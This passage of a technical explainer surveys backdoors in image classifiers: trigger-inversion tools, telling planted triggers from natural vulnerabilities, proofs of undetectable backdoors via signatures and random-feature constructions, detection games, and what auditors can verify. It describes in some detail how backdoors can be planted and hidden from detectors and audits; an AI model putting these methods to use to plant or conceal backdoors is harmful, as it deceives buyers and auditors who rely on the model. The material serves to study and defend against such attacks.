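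- One, called TABOR, is a version of Neural Cleanse with extra penalties on the size and form of the pattern.
- Four are kinds of feature visualisation, which builds an image that strongly activates either the label's logit or a unit inside the network.
- One computes ordinary adversarial patches, following Brown and colleagues.
- One, called robust feature-level adversaries, uses an image generator. It changes the generator's internal values instead of individual pixels, so its patches look more like real things.

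Each tool made 100 images for every backdoor, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten with the lowest loss. They then measured how much these images helped people identify the trigger. The tool with the image generator did best on average, and synthesis did better than attribution overall, though the researchers saw much room for improvement. TABOR's developers had already found that it had difficulty with larger and more complex triggers.

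In this test, each tool started with the label that the backdoor was known to produce and, if the trigger acted on only one class, with pictures of that class. An auditor who didn't know which label to suspect would have to make and inspect images for all 1,000 labels. At ten images each, that is 10,000 images, most of them unrelated to any backdoor.

Even a useful computed patch can be hard to interpret, because it may contain something like the tines of a fork but also affect the network through fine patterns that people don't notice. Casper and colleagues therefore developed another tool, SNAFUE, which pastes parts of natural photographs into other pictures and looks for those that produce the chosen label. If photographs of forks keep turning other pictures into "cicada", an auditor can describe the problem in one word and test it with new photographs.

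The same network contained four further backdoors that the researchers kept secret. They became a challenge in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), where entrants could use any method to identify the triggers. One entrant, Nguyen, used SNAFUE. The triggers were all everyday objects:

| Object in the picture | False label | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% |
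| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% |

A search that accepts only patterns that change the label of at least 99 per cent of pictures is poorly suited to finding backdoors like these. A chair produces the label "coho salmon" less than one time in five, so the search would reject it. Such a trigger would also be less reliable for the builder, but a tank crew would still benefit from escaping even one drone in five.

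## Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness

Suppose trigger inversion turns up a small pattern that makes the army's classifier label tanks as rabbits. This doesn't show that the supplier planted the pattern, because trigger inversion is nearly the same calculation as designing an adversarial patch, and such patches also work on honestly trained networks. A weakness that acts like a backdoor but arose in ordinary training is called a natural vulnerability.

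Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training with More Confidence* that planted and natural triggers even have the same geometry. Suppose a picture has only three pixel values and a trigger sets the third to 0.9. Every marked picture then lies on the plane where the third value is 0.9. A trigger that always works therefore corresponds to a plane on which the network gives every picture the same label. Training that nobody has tampered with can also produce such a plane.

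### TrojAI's patch experiment

Researchers in the TrojAI programme tested how much clean and backdoored networks differ in this respect, using traffic-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round. For each attack, they picked a true label at random and computed a patch meant to make the classifier give signs with that label the same wrong label. They repeated each attack five times from different random starts, on 256-by-256-pixel images.

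| Position of patch | Size | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Background, top right corner | 48 pixels | Consistently often |
| Background, top right corner | 32 pixels | Slightly less often, with more variation |
| Background, top right corner | 16 pixels | Typically under 20%, but often on a few networks |
| On the sign | 50–75% of the sign | Often, with some variation |
| On the sign | 35–50% of the sign | Less often, with more variation |
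| On the sign | 5–15% of the sign | More often on average than the smallest background patch |

The largest background patch probably worked so well because the network treated it as the main sign. The smallest patches on the sign matter most here, because they resemble the polygons the programme planted as triggers.

On average, success rates were slightly lower in backdoored networks than in clean ones. But some small and medium patches on the sign worked unusually well, and only on backdoored networks. Where the true label had a planted trigger, 73 per cent of the small patches with success rates above 80 per cent led to the same false label as the trigger. Where it had none, 18 per cent still led to a label that some planted trigger produced. Most of the patches that reproduced a trigger's effect also looked like that trigger.

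The researchers then set aside every patch that shared a true or false label with a planted trigger. For all six kinds of patch, the remaining results were similar in clean and backdoored networks. None of the remaining small patches on the sign worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the programme had built its planted triggers to work almost every time. (The sentence about this in the programme's final report seems to lack a "not". Read literally, it applies the 80 per cent ceiling to the patches that do share a label with a trigger, which contradicts the 73 per cent finding.)

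They also tested whether arbitrary patches would work. In the background, black patches and patches of random noise had no effect. On the sign, small patches showing noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always had success rates below 10 per cent. Small black patches sometimes did better, but computed patches always did best.

The researchers concluded that natural vulnerabilities were weaker than planted triggers and did not appear to have distorted the programme's scores. An auditor can't simply use 80 per cent as a dividing line, though, because the researchers knew which labels had triggers and could set those patches aside. The 80 per cent ceiling also comes from one collection of road-sign networks, many of them adversarially trained, and applies only to small patches on the sign.

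### A football field on a military base

A natural vulnerability can be an ordinary object as well as a computed patch. The TrojAI researchers give the example of a classifier that labels buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a football field and military bases seldom do, so the network may learn to treat the field as evidence of a school. It will then label some bases with a field as schools. An army that discovered this could build a football field to hide its base, which would be a deliberate attack on a network that nobody had tampered with.

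The researchers propose a way to measure such weaknesses. They keep the true class fixed and compare the error rate with and without a feature:

effect = P(error | base, field) − P(error | base, no field).

Suppose that the network mislabels 90 of 200 bases with a field and 80 of 800 without one. The error rates are 45 and 10 per cent, so the effect is 35 percentage points. To check that this isn't chance, the researchers divide the difference by its standard error. The overall error rate is 170 / 1,000 = 0.17, which gives

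0.35 / √(0.17 × 0.83 × (1/200 + 1/800)) ≈ 11.8.

With a score this high, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Attributing the difference to the field also requires the field to be independent of everything else that affects the label. This may not be true of real bases, for example if those with fields are mostly in towns. The measure also counts any wrong label, so it doesn't show that the network labels the bases as schools.

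In a trial on satellite pictures, the researchers tested the month, hour, cloud cover and map zone. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. They had tried many time windows and reported the one with the largest difference, but that choice is unlikely to explain a score this large. The hour may have been linked to something else, such as the region or the satellite. The researchers had planned to check whether clean networks with higher scores cause more false alarms, but left that for later work.

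### False alarms on clean classifiers

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the August 2020 round of TrojAI, a search program called ABS wrongly flagged 218 of 552 clean networks when set to look for polygon triggers. Many of these networks had to distinguish signs that differed only in a small central symbol, so a patch resembling one symbol was enough to change the label. The paper also describes a clean ImageNet classifier that labelled 78 per cent of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird, when a patch of 25 by 25 pixels was added to the images. The patch contained something like a junco's eye and beak.

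*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a wider search, covering 56 downloaded clean models, 40 of them image classifiers. The search found natural versions of many published backdoors, with at least one in every model and 315 in all. Three existing search programs each found between 24 and 65 of them. The total includes some easy cases, such as replacing half of a picture with half of another, which would confuse almost any classifier.

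One of their small patches covered only 0.9 per cent of the picture, about 22 by 22 pixels, yet made a clean VGG16 network give the chosen label to 93.82 per cent of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures. A planted trigger they used for comparison covered 4.6 per cent. An auditor who expected natural patches to be larger or less reliable than planted ones would have judged this one planted. TrojAI's lower ceiling may be due to its networks' adversarial training, or to the rain, fog and other effects under which its patches had to work.

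IARPA introduced adversarial training in the December 2020 round to suppress natural triggers, and ABS's false alarm rate fell. But in the February 2021 round, the clean networks that at least half of the teams misjudged tended to have had the strongest adversarial training, the only setting that clearly distinguished them from other clean networks. There were only six such networks among 144, and many others with strong adversarial training were not misjudged as often. The same tendency appeared in a later round on text classifiers, where 36 of 252 clean networks were misjudged by at least half of the teams. The researchers did not establish a cause.

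Adversarial training may remove some small natural triggers, but it may also make clean and backdoored networks harder to tell apart. *Odyssey* (2020) reports that its detector did worst on TrojAI's adversarially trained networks, and suggests that the training changed the shape of the boundaries between labels. Adversarial training also doesn't reliably remove natural patches. Tao and colleagues tested five adversarially trained ImageNet networks and still found small patches that worked more than 70 per cent of the time in the more mildly trained ones. With the strongest training, a successful patch had to be much larger, but accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 56.13 per cent, compared with 75.80 per cent for a normal network.

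Some false alarms arise simply because the search has too few pictures to work with. In the February 2021 round, the testers supplied 2 to 5 clean pictures instead of the earlier 10 to 20, and ABS flagged 355 of 504 clean networks in its search for polygons. With so few pictures, a search can easily find a pattern that works on all of them but on few others. The auditor can rule this out by trying the pattern on many new pictures.

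### Evidence of intent

A small pattern that works almost every time deserves suspicion, but the patch on VGG16 shows that a clean network can have one too. A builder who wants to be able to deny planting a trigger could also make it less reliable or larger. A trigger that works 70 per cent of the time looks like many natural vulnerabilities and still hides most of the tanks. A larger trigger is less suspicious because natural patches become easier to find as the permitted size grows.

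The pattern's simplicity may be better evidence of a planted trigger. Patches that exploit an ordinary weakness usually need carefully computed contents, so a plain yellow square that changed the label almost every time would be hard to explain as an accident. A cautious builder would therefore plant a trigger that looks like a computed patch, but this gives up much of the practical advantage of planting one.

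Natural vulnerabilities often connect similar classes, such as two small birds. A pattern that makes a classifier mistake tanks for rabbits and affects nothing else is more suspicious, especially if the supplier's side owns the tanks. But Tao and colleagues also found natural patches that made classifiers mistake one particular class for another. Someone planting a trigger could also choose a more plausible mistake, such as labelling a tank as a "tractor", which is one of ImageNet's labels. That would hide the tank from a search for military equipment just as well.

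**Resemblance to the target.** If a patch makes the network output "junco" because it looks like part of a junco, the weakness is probably natural. Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a test called EX-RAY, which compares features inside the network. For hummingbirds and juncos, it works as follows:

1. Find the smallest set of internal units whose values, when swapped between hummingbird and junco pictures, also swap the labels.
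2. Do the same for hummingbird pictures with and without the patch.
3. If the two sets overlap heavily, or can do each other's job, treat the patch as natural.

On the August 2020 networks, EX-RAY cut ABS's false alarms about polygons from 218 to 19, but it also cut the number of backdoored networks that ABS caught from 254 to 198 out of 276. In one network that EX-RAY wrongly cleared, the trigger was a red polygon and a red border helped to distinguish the two signs. A builder could arrange such a match by choosing a trigger that shares colours or shapes with the target class. Liu and colleagues also trained a network to process marked pictures much as it processed the target class. At the strongest usable setting, ABS with EX-RAY still flagged this network, but it also flagged 65 per cent of clean networks, so a flag was weak evidence of a backdoor. The network's accuracy had fallen from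 89 to 82 per cent, which a buyer might notice.

**Resistance to removal.** Planted triggers seem easier to train away than natural ones. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored networks to ignore the patterns that a search had found, then searched again. The smallest working pattern grew from 19 to 97 pixels in the backdoored networks, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. On average, the training method of Wang, Zhai and colleagues cut the success rate of planted triggers by a factor of about 55 and that of natural ones by a factor of only 1.75. If a pattern disappears after a little retraining, someone may have planted it. A pattern that survives is weaker evidence of an ordinary weakness, because whoever plants a trigger can tie it to features that the network needs for its normal work.

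The most direct evidence would be training pictures that contain the pattern and have false labels. A few hundred tanks with yellow squares, all labelled "wood rabbit", would be hard to explain innocently. But the auditor needs the real training data, and a dishonest supplier can hand over a cleaned copy. A useful check is to train a new network on that copy and see whether the pattern works on it too. Tao and colleagues computed natural patches to work on three networks at once, and most also worked more than 70 per cent of the time on other networks trained on the same data. A pattern that works only on the supplier's network would therefore be somewhat suspicious, but it wouldn't be proof, because natural patches don't always transfer.

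Even the real training data may contain nothing that looks wrong. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and kept the correct labels. A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, yet the trained network tended to label other things as cats when they had hats on. Similarly, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network output "tennis ball" even if nobody tampered with its ImageNet training data. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can separate triggers from ordinary features without assuming something about the data or the attack.

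They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which each extra training example changes the network's output most. They reason that any stronger feature would make a better trigger. This is a sensible way to decide which pictures to remove, but it can't establish intent, because the strongest feature may be natural. Checks designed for artificial triggers also do poorly when the trigger is an everyday object. When Wenger and Bhattacharjee trained networks on collections with such triggers, Neural Cleanse flagged the right label in only 16 per cent of the networks. The best of three methods for finding the poisoned pictures identified 65 per cent of them.

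A builder would be hardest to accuse if they strengthened a weakness that honest training had already produced. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, did this to networks that were already trained. They found the direction inside a network that best separated two classes, such as ships and trucks, and changed the weights of one layer to make the network more sensitive along it. They then computed a pattern that pushed pictures of ships in that direction. On ResNet18, the pattern made the network classify ships as trucks 33 per cent of the time before the change and 93 per cent afterwards, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 94 to 91 per cent. On another network, a pattern for making cars classify as trucks already worked 91 per cent of the time, and the change raised this only to 95 per cent.

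Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations of network and classes that Eggen and colleagues tested. An auditor with the original weights could see the change, but a buyer normally receives only the altered ones. The builder could truthfully say that the weakness came from ordinary training, without saying who had strengthened it. Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no practical test of the weights would expose the change. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove this for a different kind of backdoor. The weights of honest and backdoored networks there follow almost the same distribution, so an auditor who had only the weights would find almost no evidence of intent.

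## What has been proved about triggers no auditor can find

For years, researchers published new ways to plant backdoors and new ways to find them, but nobody could show whether a better detector could always find a backdoor that existing ones missed. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some kinds of classifier can contain backdoors that no practical detector can find, including detectors not yet invented, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

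### What "undetectable" means

The definitions compare an honest training program, which returns a classifier, with a dishonest one, which also returns a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the label the classifier gives a picture by altering the picture slightly. A detector counts as practical if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n⁵.

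A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no practical detector can tell which program produced the classifier just by submitting pictures and reading the answers. It is white-box undetectable if no practical detector can tell even with all the weights and the training data. The detector may do slightly better than a coin toss, but its advantage must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

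Goldwasser and colleagues also call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing many marked pictures doesn't help people who lack the key make new ones. A backdoor triggered by a yellow square is replicable, since anyone who has seen the square can paint another.

### A classifier that checks a signature

A simple version of the black-box backdoor resembles a combination lock. For pictures, the builder could divide the 150,528 pixel values into 100 groups and make a secret list that says "odd" or "even" for each group. The lock opens if the sum of the brightness levels in every group matches the list. An ordinary picture has a 1 in 2^100 chance of matching, so accuracy tests will practically never open the lock. Someone who knows the list can open it with any picture by changing at most 100 values by one level each.

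However, anyone who reads the weights or collects enough marked pictures can work out the list. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replaced it with a digital signature, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but producing one for a new message requires the signing key.

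The builder puts the verification key in the classifier and keeps the signing key. The classifier then treats most of the picture as a message w, a small part as a requested label y, and another part as a signature s:

```
if s is a valid signature of (w, y): output the label y
otherwise: output the honest classifier's label
```

The backdoored classifier gives the same answers as the honest one to every picture without a valid signature. An auditor therefore learns nothing about the backdoor from ordinary pictures, however many they submit, and would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because a valid signature for one picture doesn't help anyone sign another. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

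The signature backdoor works with any classifier, but only against an auditor who doesn't have the weights. An auditor who has them still can't find a picture that triggers the backdoor, but may notice that the network contains a signature check, which an image classifier doesn't need. Eggen and colleagues consider the check easy to discover by inspection. Goldwasser and colleagues sketched a version whose check is a shallow neural network, but couldn't prove that it would go unnoticed. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the signature backdoor to image classification and identifies the computation needed for the signatures as the method's main drawback.

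Retraining may not remove such a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a builder can make any network immune to gradient descent by combining three copies of it and outputting the majority answer. A small change to any one weight never changes the majority, so every entry of the gradient is zero and training doesn't change the weights. But a buyer would probably become suspicious if retraining had no effect.

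### Random numbers with a hidden pattern

The white-box backdoor applies to a simpler kind of classifier, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. In a method called random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, the program computes many features of the form

feature(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b)).

Here g is a list of random numbers, one for each pixel value, and g · x is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its number in g. The shift b is also random. Training sets only the weight of each feature, and the sign of the weighted sum decides between two labels, such as "tank" and "not a tank".

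The cosine changes sign when the number in the inner brackets grows by any whole number plus a half. The builder therefore chooses a secret change k to the picture, and draws every list g so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. For example, if the number in the brackets is 0.1 for some picture, the feature is 0.81. If g · k is 3.5, adding k raises the number to 3.6 and the feature becomes −0.81. The same happens to all the other features, so the weighted sum also changes sign and the label flips. This works for any weights that training produces, unless the sum was very close to zero.

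Each list g still looks like a set of independent draws from a normal distribution. The pattern shows up only in the sums g · k, which cluster around values halfway between whole numbers in a tampered network but not in an untampered one. Researchers call this pattern "Gaussian pancakes" because the lists lie in thin parallel layers. An auditor who knew k could check for it quickly, but without k would have to find one direction in a space with a huge number of dimensions.

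The proof that this search is hard relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Bruna and colleagues had shown that an efficient way to recognise the pancakes would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest steps between points of any lattice. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on there being none. Bogdanov and colleagues noted in July 2026 that cryptographers had examined these assumptions extensively while setting standards for such encryption.

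Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for random networks whose units replace negative values with zero. The builder makes the random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves few of the inputs. Detecting this is a problem called sparse PCA. Its supposed difficulty rests on the difficulty of finding a small group of points, all connected to one another, hidden among randomly connected points.

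In both constructions the builder tampers only with the random numbers. A supplier could therefore use exactly the data and program the buyer specified, and even prove it, yet still deliver a backdoor. To prevent this, the buyer would also have to control where the random numbers came from. The weakness of these backdoors is that they are replicable, because anyone who has the same picture with and without the change can subtract one from the other and get k.

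Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with ordinary Python tools. The key changed 10 of the 64 input values, and the network had 1,200 features. The backdoored network classified 68.8 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4 per cent for an honest network. The key flipped 86.9 per cent of labels at first, and at least 99.8 per cent once they made the sums g · k lie closer to the halves. They found no significant difference from honest networks in six statistical comparisons.

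These tests can't confirm the theorem, which concerns what happens as networks grow. Collins and colleagues point out that the lattice problems may not be hard at the sizes they used, just as small numbers are easy to factor even though factoring is hard in general. They also note that someone who kept a log of inputs might see the same change in many of them.

Their control test suggests that the backdoor, even if it is impossible to detect, gives the builder little advantage over other attackers. A random fake key flipped 48.9 per cent of labels, so someone without the real key could probably flip a label after about two random tries. Bogdanov and colleagues argue more generally that, in the cosine construction, an attacker without the key can efficiently do better than the builder can with the key.

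### What this means for certifying robustness

A buyer would like proof that a classifier has no adversarial examples within some limit. If a future training method always produced classifiers with this property, and a builder could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in them, a backdoored classifier would be vulnerable on every picture, yet no practical program could tell it from a robust one. Any practical certification program would therefore have to either certify backdoored classifiers or reject robust ones.

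Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for random features, even if the last layer is trained with a method designed for robustness. They have not proved it for adversarial training of a network like ResNet-50. The signature backdoor works with any training method, but it only rules out certificates based on submitting pictures and reading the classifier's answers.

### Extensions to deep networks

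Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the sparse PCA idea to already trained image classifiers. They changed only the last, fully connected layers. First they randomly picked a few of the features that enter these layers and computed a pixel change of at most 24 levels that shifted mainly those features. They used the average shift as a secret direction. Then they made some weights more sensitive along that direction and added random noise to them to hide the change.

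Telling the backdoored network from a copy with only the noise is provably as hard as sparse principal component analysis (PCA). The table shows some results on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and German road signs. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
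| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Road signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Road signs | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Three detectors that search for triggers, including Neural Cleanse, did little better than guessing. The share of networks they flagged differed between backdoored and noise-only networks by an average of 0.12, compared with 1 for a perfect detector. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect from ResNet-18 could often have noticed the backdoor with a much simpler test, because it lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points. Under the theorem, any practical detector's advantage falls towards zero as the layers get wider, but the rate is unknown, and these networks were apparently too small for the theorem to apply. The backdoor was much harder to notice in the vision transformers.

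Eggen and colleagues object that the comparison uses a network with noise added to its weights, and ordinary training wouldn't produce such a network. Choudhary and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that the noisy copy gives almost exactly the same labels as the original, so a sound detector has to accept it as clean. This seems a fair answer if the auditor only wants to know whether there is a backdoor, though a comparison with the original weights would still show that someone had altered them.

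The backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues has a stronger guarantee, since even an auditor with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of detecting it. Their network starts with a random layer that reduces the picture's n values to a much shorter list. The builder picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s and draws the layer so that it almost cancels z, so adding z to a picture hardly changes the network's output. Honest random layers also almost cancel some lists of this kind, although nobody can find them efficiently. An auditor with enough computing power to find z would therefore find similar lists in an honest network.

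However, this backdoor keeps the output nearly the same when it should have changed, while the tank's owner needs a marking that changes the output from "tank" to "wood rabbit". The proof also requires that training never changes the random layer and that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and ResNet-50 is not built this way.

Bogdanov and colleagues also discuss a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues, which covers a wider class of networks and some language models. It scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn how it works from its code. This scrambling is still far too slow for practical use, and the honest networks used for comparison must also contain scrambled programs. So there is still no proof that a backdoored classifier is indistinguishable from one trained honestly in the usual way.

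These theorems are compatible with the successful detections in the TrojAI programme. The programme's networks mostly had backdoors from poisoned training pictures, which leave traces that detectors can learn to recognise. The theorems show that some other backdoors leave no usable traces. If an army's detector finds nothing, the army can be more confident that the network has no ordinary backdoor, but it has little evidence about whether the builder hid one using cryptography. Judging by the work of Collins and colleagues, such a builder doesn't need rare skills, but the buyer must accept a suitable kind of network.

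### Whether such a trigger would survive paint and a camera

A digital signature is valid only if every bit is right and it matches the message it signs. In the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, that message is the rest of the picture. A crew can't paint a signature for a photograph that the enemy's drone hasn't taken yet, and a slight change in the light would make the signature invalid.

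The builder could avoid this problem by putting a fixed message and its signature into the marking, like a QR code, and building a reader for it into the classifier. Error-correcting codes, which Goldwasser and colleagues suggest for making the signature less fragile, would let the reader tolerate some damaged cells. Submitting ordinary pictures still wouldn't reveal the backdoor. But anyone who photographed the tank could copy the marking onto another object, so the backdoor would no longer be non-replicable in any useful sense.

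A signature trigger would also have to be very large. A common type of signature has 512 bits, which would fill a grid of about 23 by 23 cells. If the 7-metre tank spans 100 pixels and each cell is two pixels wide, the grid would be about 3.2 metres across, even without error correction. A plain yellow square would be far more practical. Nobody appears to have tested a signature trigger in print.

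The cosine backdoor would also be fragile. If the camera recorded the change k at 90 per cent of its intended strength, a sum of 3.5 would become 3.15 and one of 6.5 would become 5.85. In the earlier example, the feature of 0.81 would become 0 or 0.95 instead of −0.81. The features would no longer flip sign together, so the label might stay the same. Choudhary and colleagues added their triggers to image files, not to objects.

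### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

If an auditor can't judge the network, it may still be possible to judge each picture as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game about functions that give every input the label 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a source of random inputs and an honest function f from an agreed class.
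2. The source produces the trigger x* at random.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give x* a different label from the one f gives, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can get as many random inputs with their labels as time allows.

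The game would be unfair to the defender if the attacker knew the trigger, x*, from the start. Suppose that every function in the class labels one input 1 and all others 0. An attacker who knew x* could choose an f that labels x* as 1 and an f* that labels some other random input as 1. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see an input labelled 0, and could only guess which function it had. Under the real rules, the attacker must choose f before learning x*. To change the label of a random x* from 0 to 1, f* must then have x* as its only input labelled 1, and the defender will notice because a random input almost never gets that label.

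With unlimited computing, the defender's chances depend on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, take the rules that label a number 1 if it is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. They can give a single number either label, but they can never label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0, so the VC dimension is 1. More flexible classes have higher VC dimensions.

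Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is roughly 1 minus a constant times the VC dimension times ε, and never less than a half. The defender can win almost every time if the backdoor is rare enough that ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because a simple class allows few rare exceptions.

The defender wins by learning a replacement for the suspect function. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the label of the suspicious input. The sample has at most about a one in five chance of including any input whose label the attacker changed, so the prediction usually matches the label the original function would give. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect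 function.

If ε is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs. With a VC dimension of 100, the proof limits the chance of a wrong verdict to about

3 × 100 / 200,000 = 0.15 per cent.

With a VC dimension of 100,000, the same formula gives 150 per cent, which guarantees nothing. A classifier with 25 million weights probably has a VC dimension in the millions or more. The general method also takes exponential time, but a fast version exists for any class that a program can learn efficiently from examples.

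For decision trees, defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, each depending on the earlier results, until it reaches a label. Christiano and colleagues' defender counts the tests and flags the input if there are too many.

Suppose that a tree has 1,000 end points and that every input is equally likely. An end point that takes 20 questions to reach receives one input in 2^20, so the chance that a random input needs 20 or more questions is at most 1,000 / 2^20, or about 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that the backdoor may alter at most one input in 2^40. The honest and backdoored trees give different outputs for every input that follows the same path as the trigger through both trees. To keep this group within the limit, the two paths must have at least 40 questions in total. For a random trigger, the path through the honest tree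 almost certainly has fewer than 20, so the path through the backdoored tree must have more than 20. A defender can detect this by running the tree once on the input and counting the questions.

Christiano and colleagues proved that no practical defender can protect all circuits (programs made of simple logical steps) of moderate size. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as does a method of scrambling programs called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. The attacker starts with a scrambled function whose labels look random, then scrambles a version that differs only at the trigger input x*. Even with x* and the whole program, the defender can't tell whether the label at x* is the original one.

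Neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so no practical defence of this kind works for every network. However, the honest function in the proof is nothing like a classifier trained on photographs, and the result leaves open whether a defence exists for such classifiers. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether one exists even for circuits with few layers.

The random trigger also limits how far the positive results apply to the tank, because the enemy chooses the yellow square deliberately and marked tanks may never appear among the random inputs. The same restriction makes the negative result stronger, since the defender loses even though the attacker can't choose the trigger.

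### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that averaging a classifier's scores over randomly altered copies of a picture removes the effect of any change that is small compared with the alterations. This works for any classifier, even a malicious one. But the average stays accurate only if the true answers vary smoothly between similar pictures, and the user has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A painted square changes its pixels by far more than the noise most classifiers could tolerate.

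Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use a regularity in the true answers instead. Suppose the right answer for an input x is 3x, in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 100, so that 101 counts as 0. A backdoored model is correct everywhere except at 20, where it answers 0 instead of 60. To get the answer for 20, the user picks a random number, such as 47, and asks the model about 20 + 47, which is 67, and about 47. The model answers 100 and 40, and the difference is 60, which is correct. Only two of the 101 possible random numbers would make the user ask about 20 itself. Repeating the process and taking the most common result therefore almost always gives the right answer, without showing the user whether there was a backdoor.

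The method needs only the model's answers, not its weights, so it works even against a white-box undetectable backdoor, provided the true answers follow a suitable rule. According to Christiano and colleagues, the proofs cover correcting single answers when the true function is almost linear or almost a polynomial, and building a complete clean model when a few regular, wave-like patterns account for much of the true function. Nobody has shown that the correct labels of photographs follow any of these rules. If a user adds a picture of random noise to a picture of a tank, the result has no label from which the user could work out the tank's label.

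## What an auditor needs, and protection when no trigger is found

An auditor with more access to a classifier can rule out more backdoors, though no auditor can rule out all of them. An army that buys a classifier may only be allowed to submit pictures to it, or may also get the weights, the training data and the code. The table lists levels of access from least to most, and each row includes the access in the rows above it.

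| Access | What an auditor can expose | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Poor accuracy on a class of ordinary pictures; a trigger that the auditor happens to guess | Almost every planted trigger, however the builder planted it |
| Architecture and weights | A file that someone swapped after release; an odd connection or a signature check in the design; unusually large weights for one label | Backdoors spread thinly over many weights |
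| Clean reference pictures | Small triggers from poisoned pictures or altered weights, through trigger inversion | Large or scattered triggers; pairs of labels that the auditor had no time to search; cryptographic backdoors |
| Comparable clean models | Traces that poisoning often leaves in the weights; changes to a public original | Backdoors in networks unlike the examples; a backdoor already in the original |
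| Training data and code | Marked pictures with false labels; sabotaged code | Poison that the supplier removed from its copy; tampering with the random numbers, or with the weights after training |
| Power to retrain from scratch | Differences between the supplier's network and an honest one | Poison still in the data; a backdoor in the architecture; natural vulnerabilities |

Giving an auditor access to the model's weights, rather than only letting them query it, probably helps most, because trigger inversion needs a gradient. It also needs clean pictures, which an army that already photographs vehicles can easily get. Comparable clean models are harder to find, especially if the supplier uses its own model design.

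An auditor who retrains the network tests the supplier's version and also produces a replacement for it. If the army uses a standard design, its own code and its own random numbers, the main remaining danger is poisoned pictures, so the army also needs data it can trust. By then it has done most of the work it was paying the supplier to do, so buyers have a reason to look for evidence that takes less work to get.

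### Evidence about how a supplier made the network

A supplier can digitally sign the weights file, which proves that the holder of a particular key released it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature would reveal whether an attacker had replaced a good network during the download. It doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier, who can sign a backdoored network, or against an employee who altered the weights before the supplier signed them.

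A record of data sources lists where the training pictures came from, ideally with a hash for each picture. The hashes help detect pictures substituted through the expired web addresses described earlier, because a substituted picture won't match its hash. But if the pictures were already poisoned when the supplier computed the hashes, every hash will match. An auditor also can't tell from the list alone whether the supplier used other pictures.

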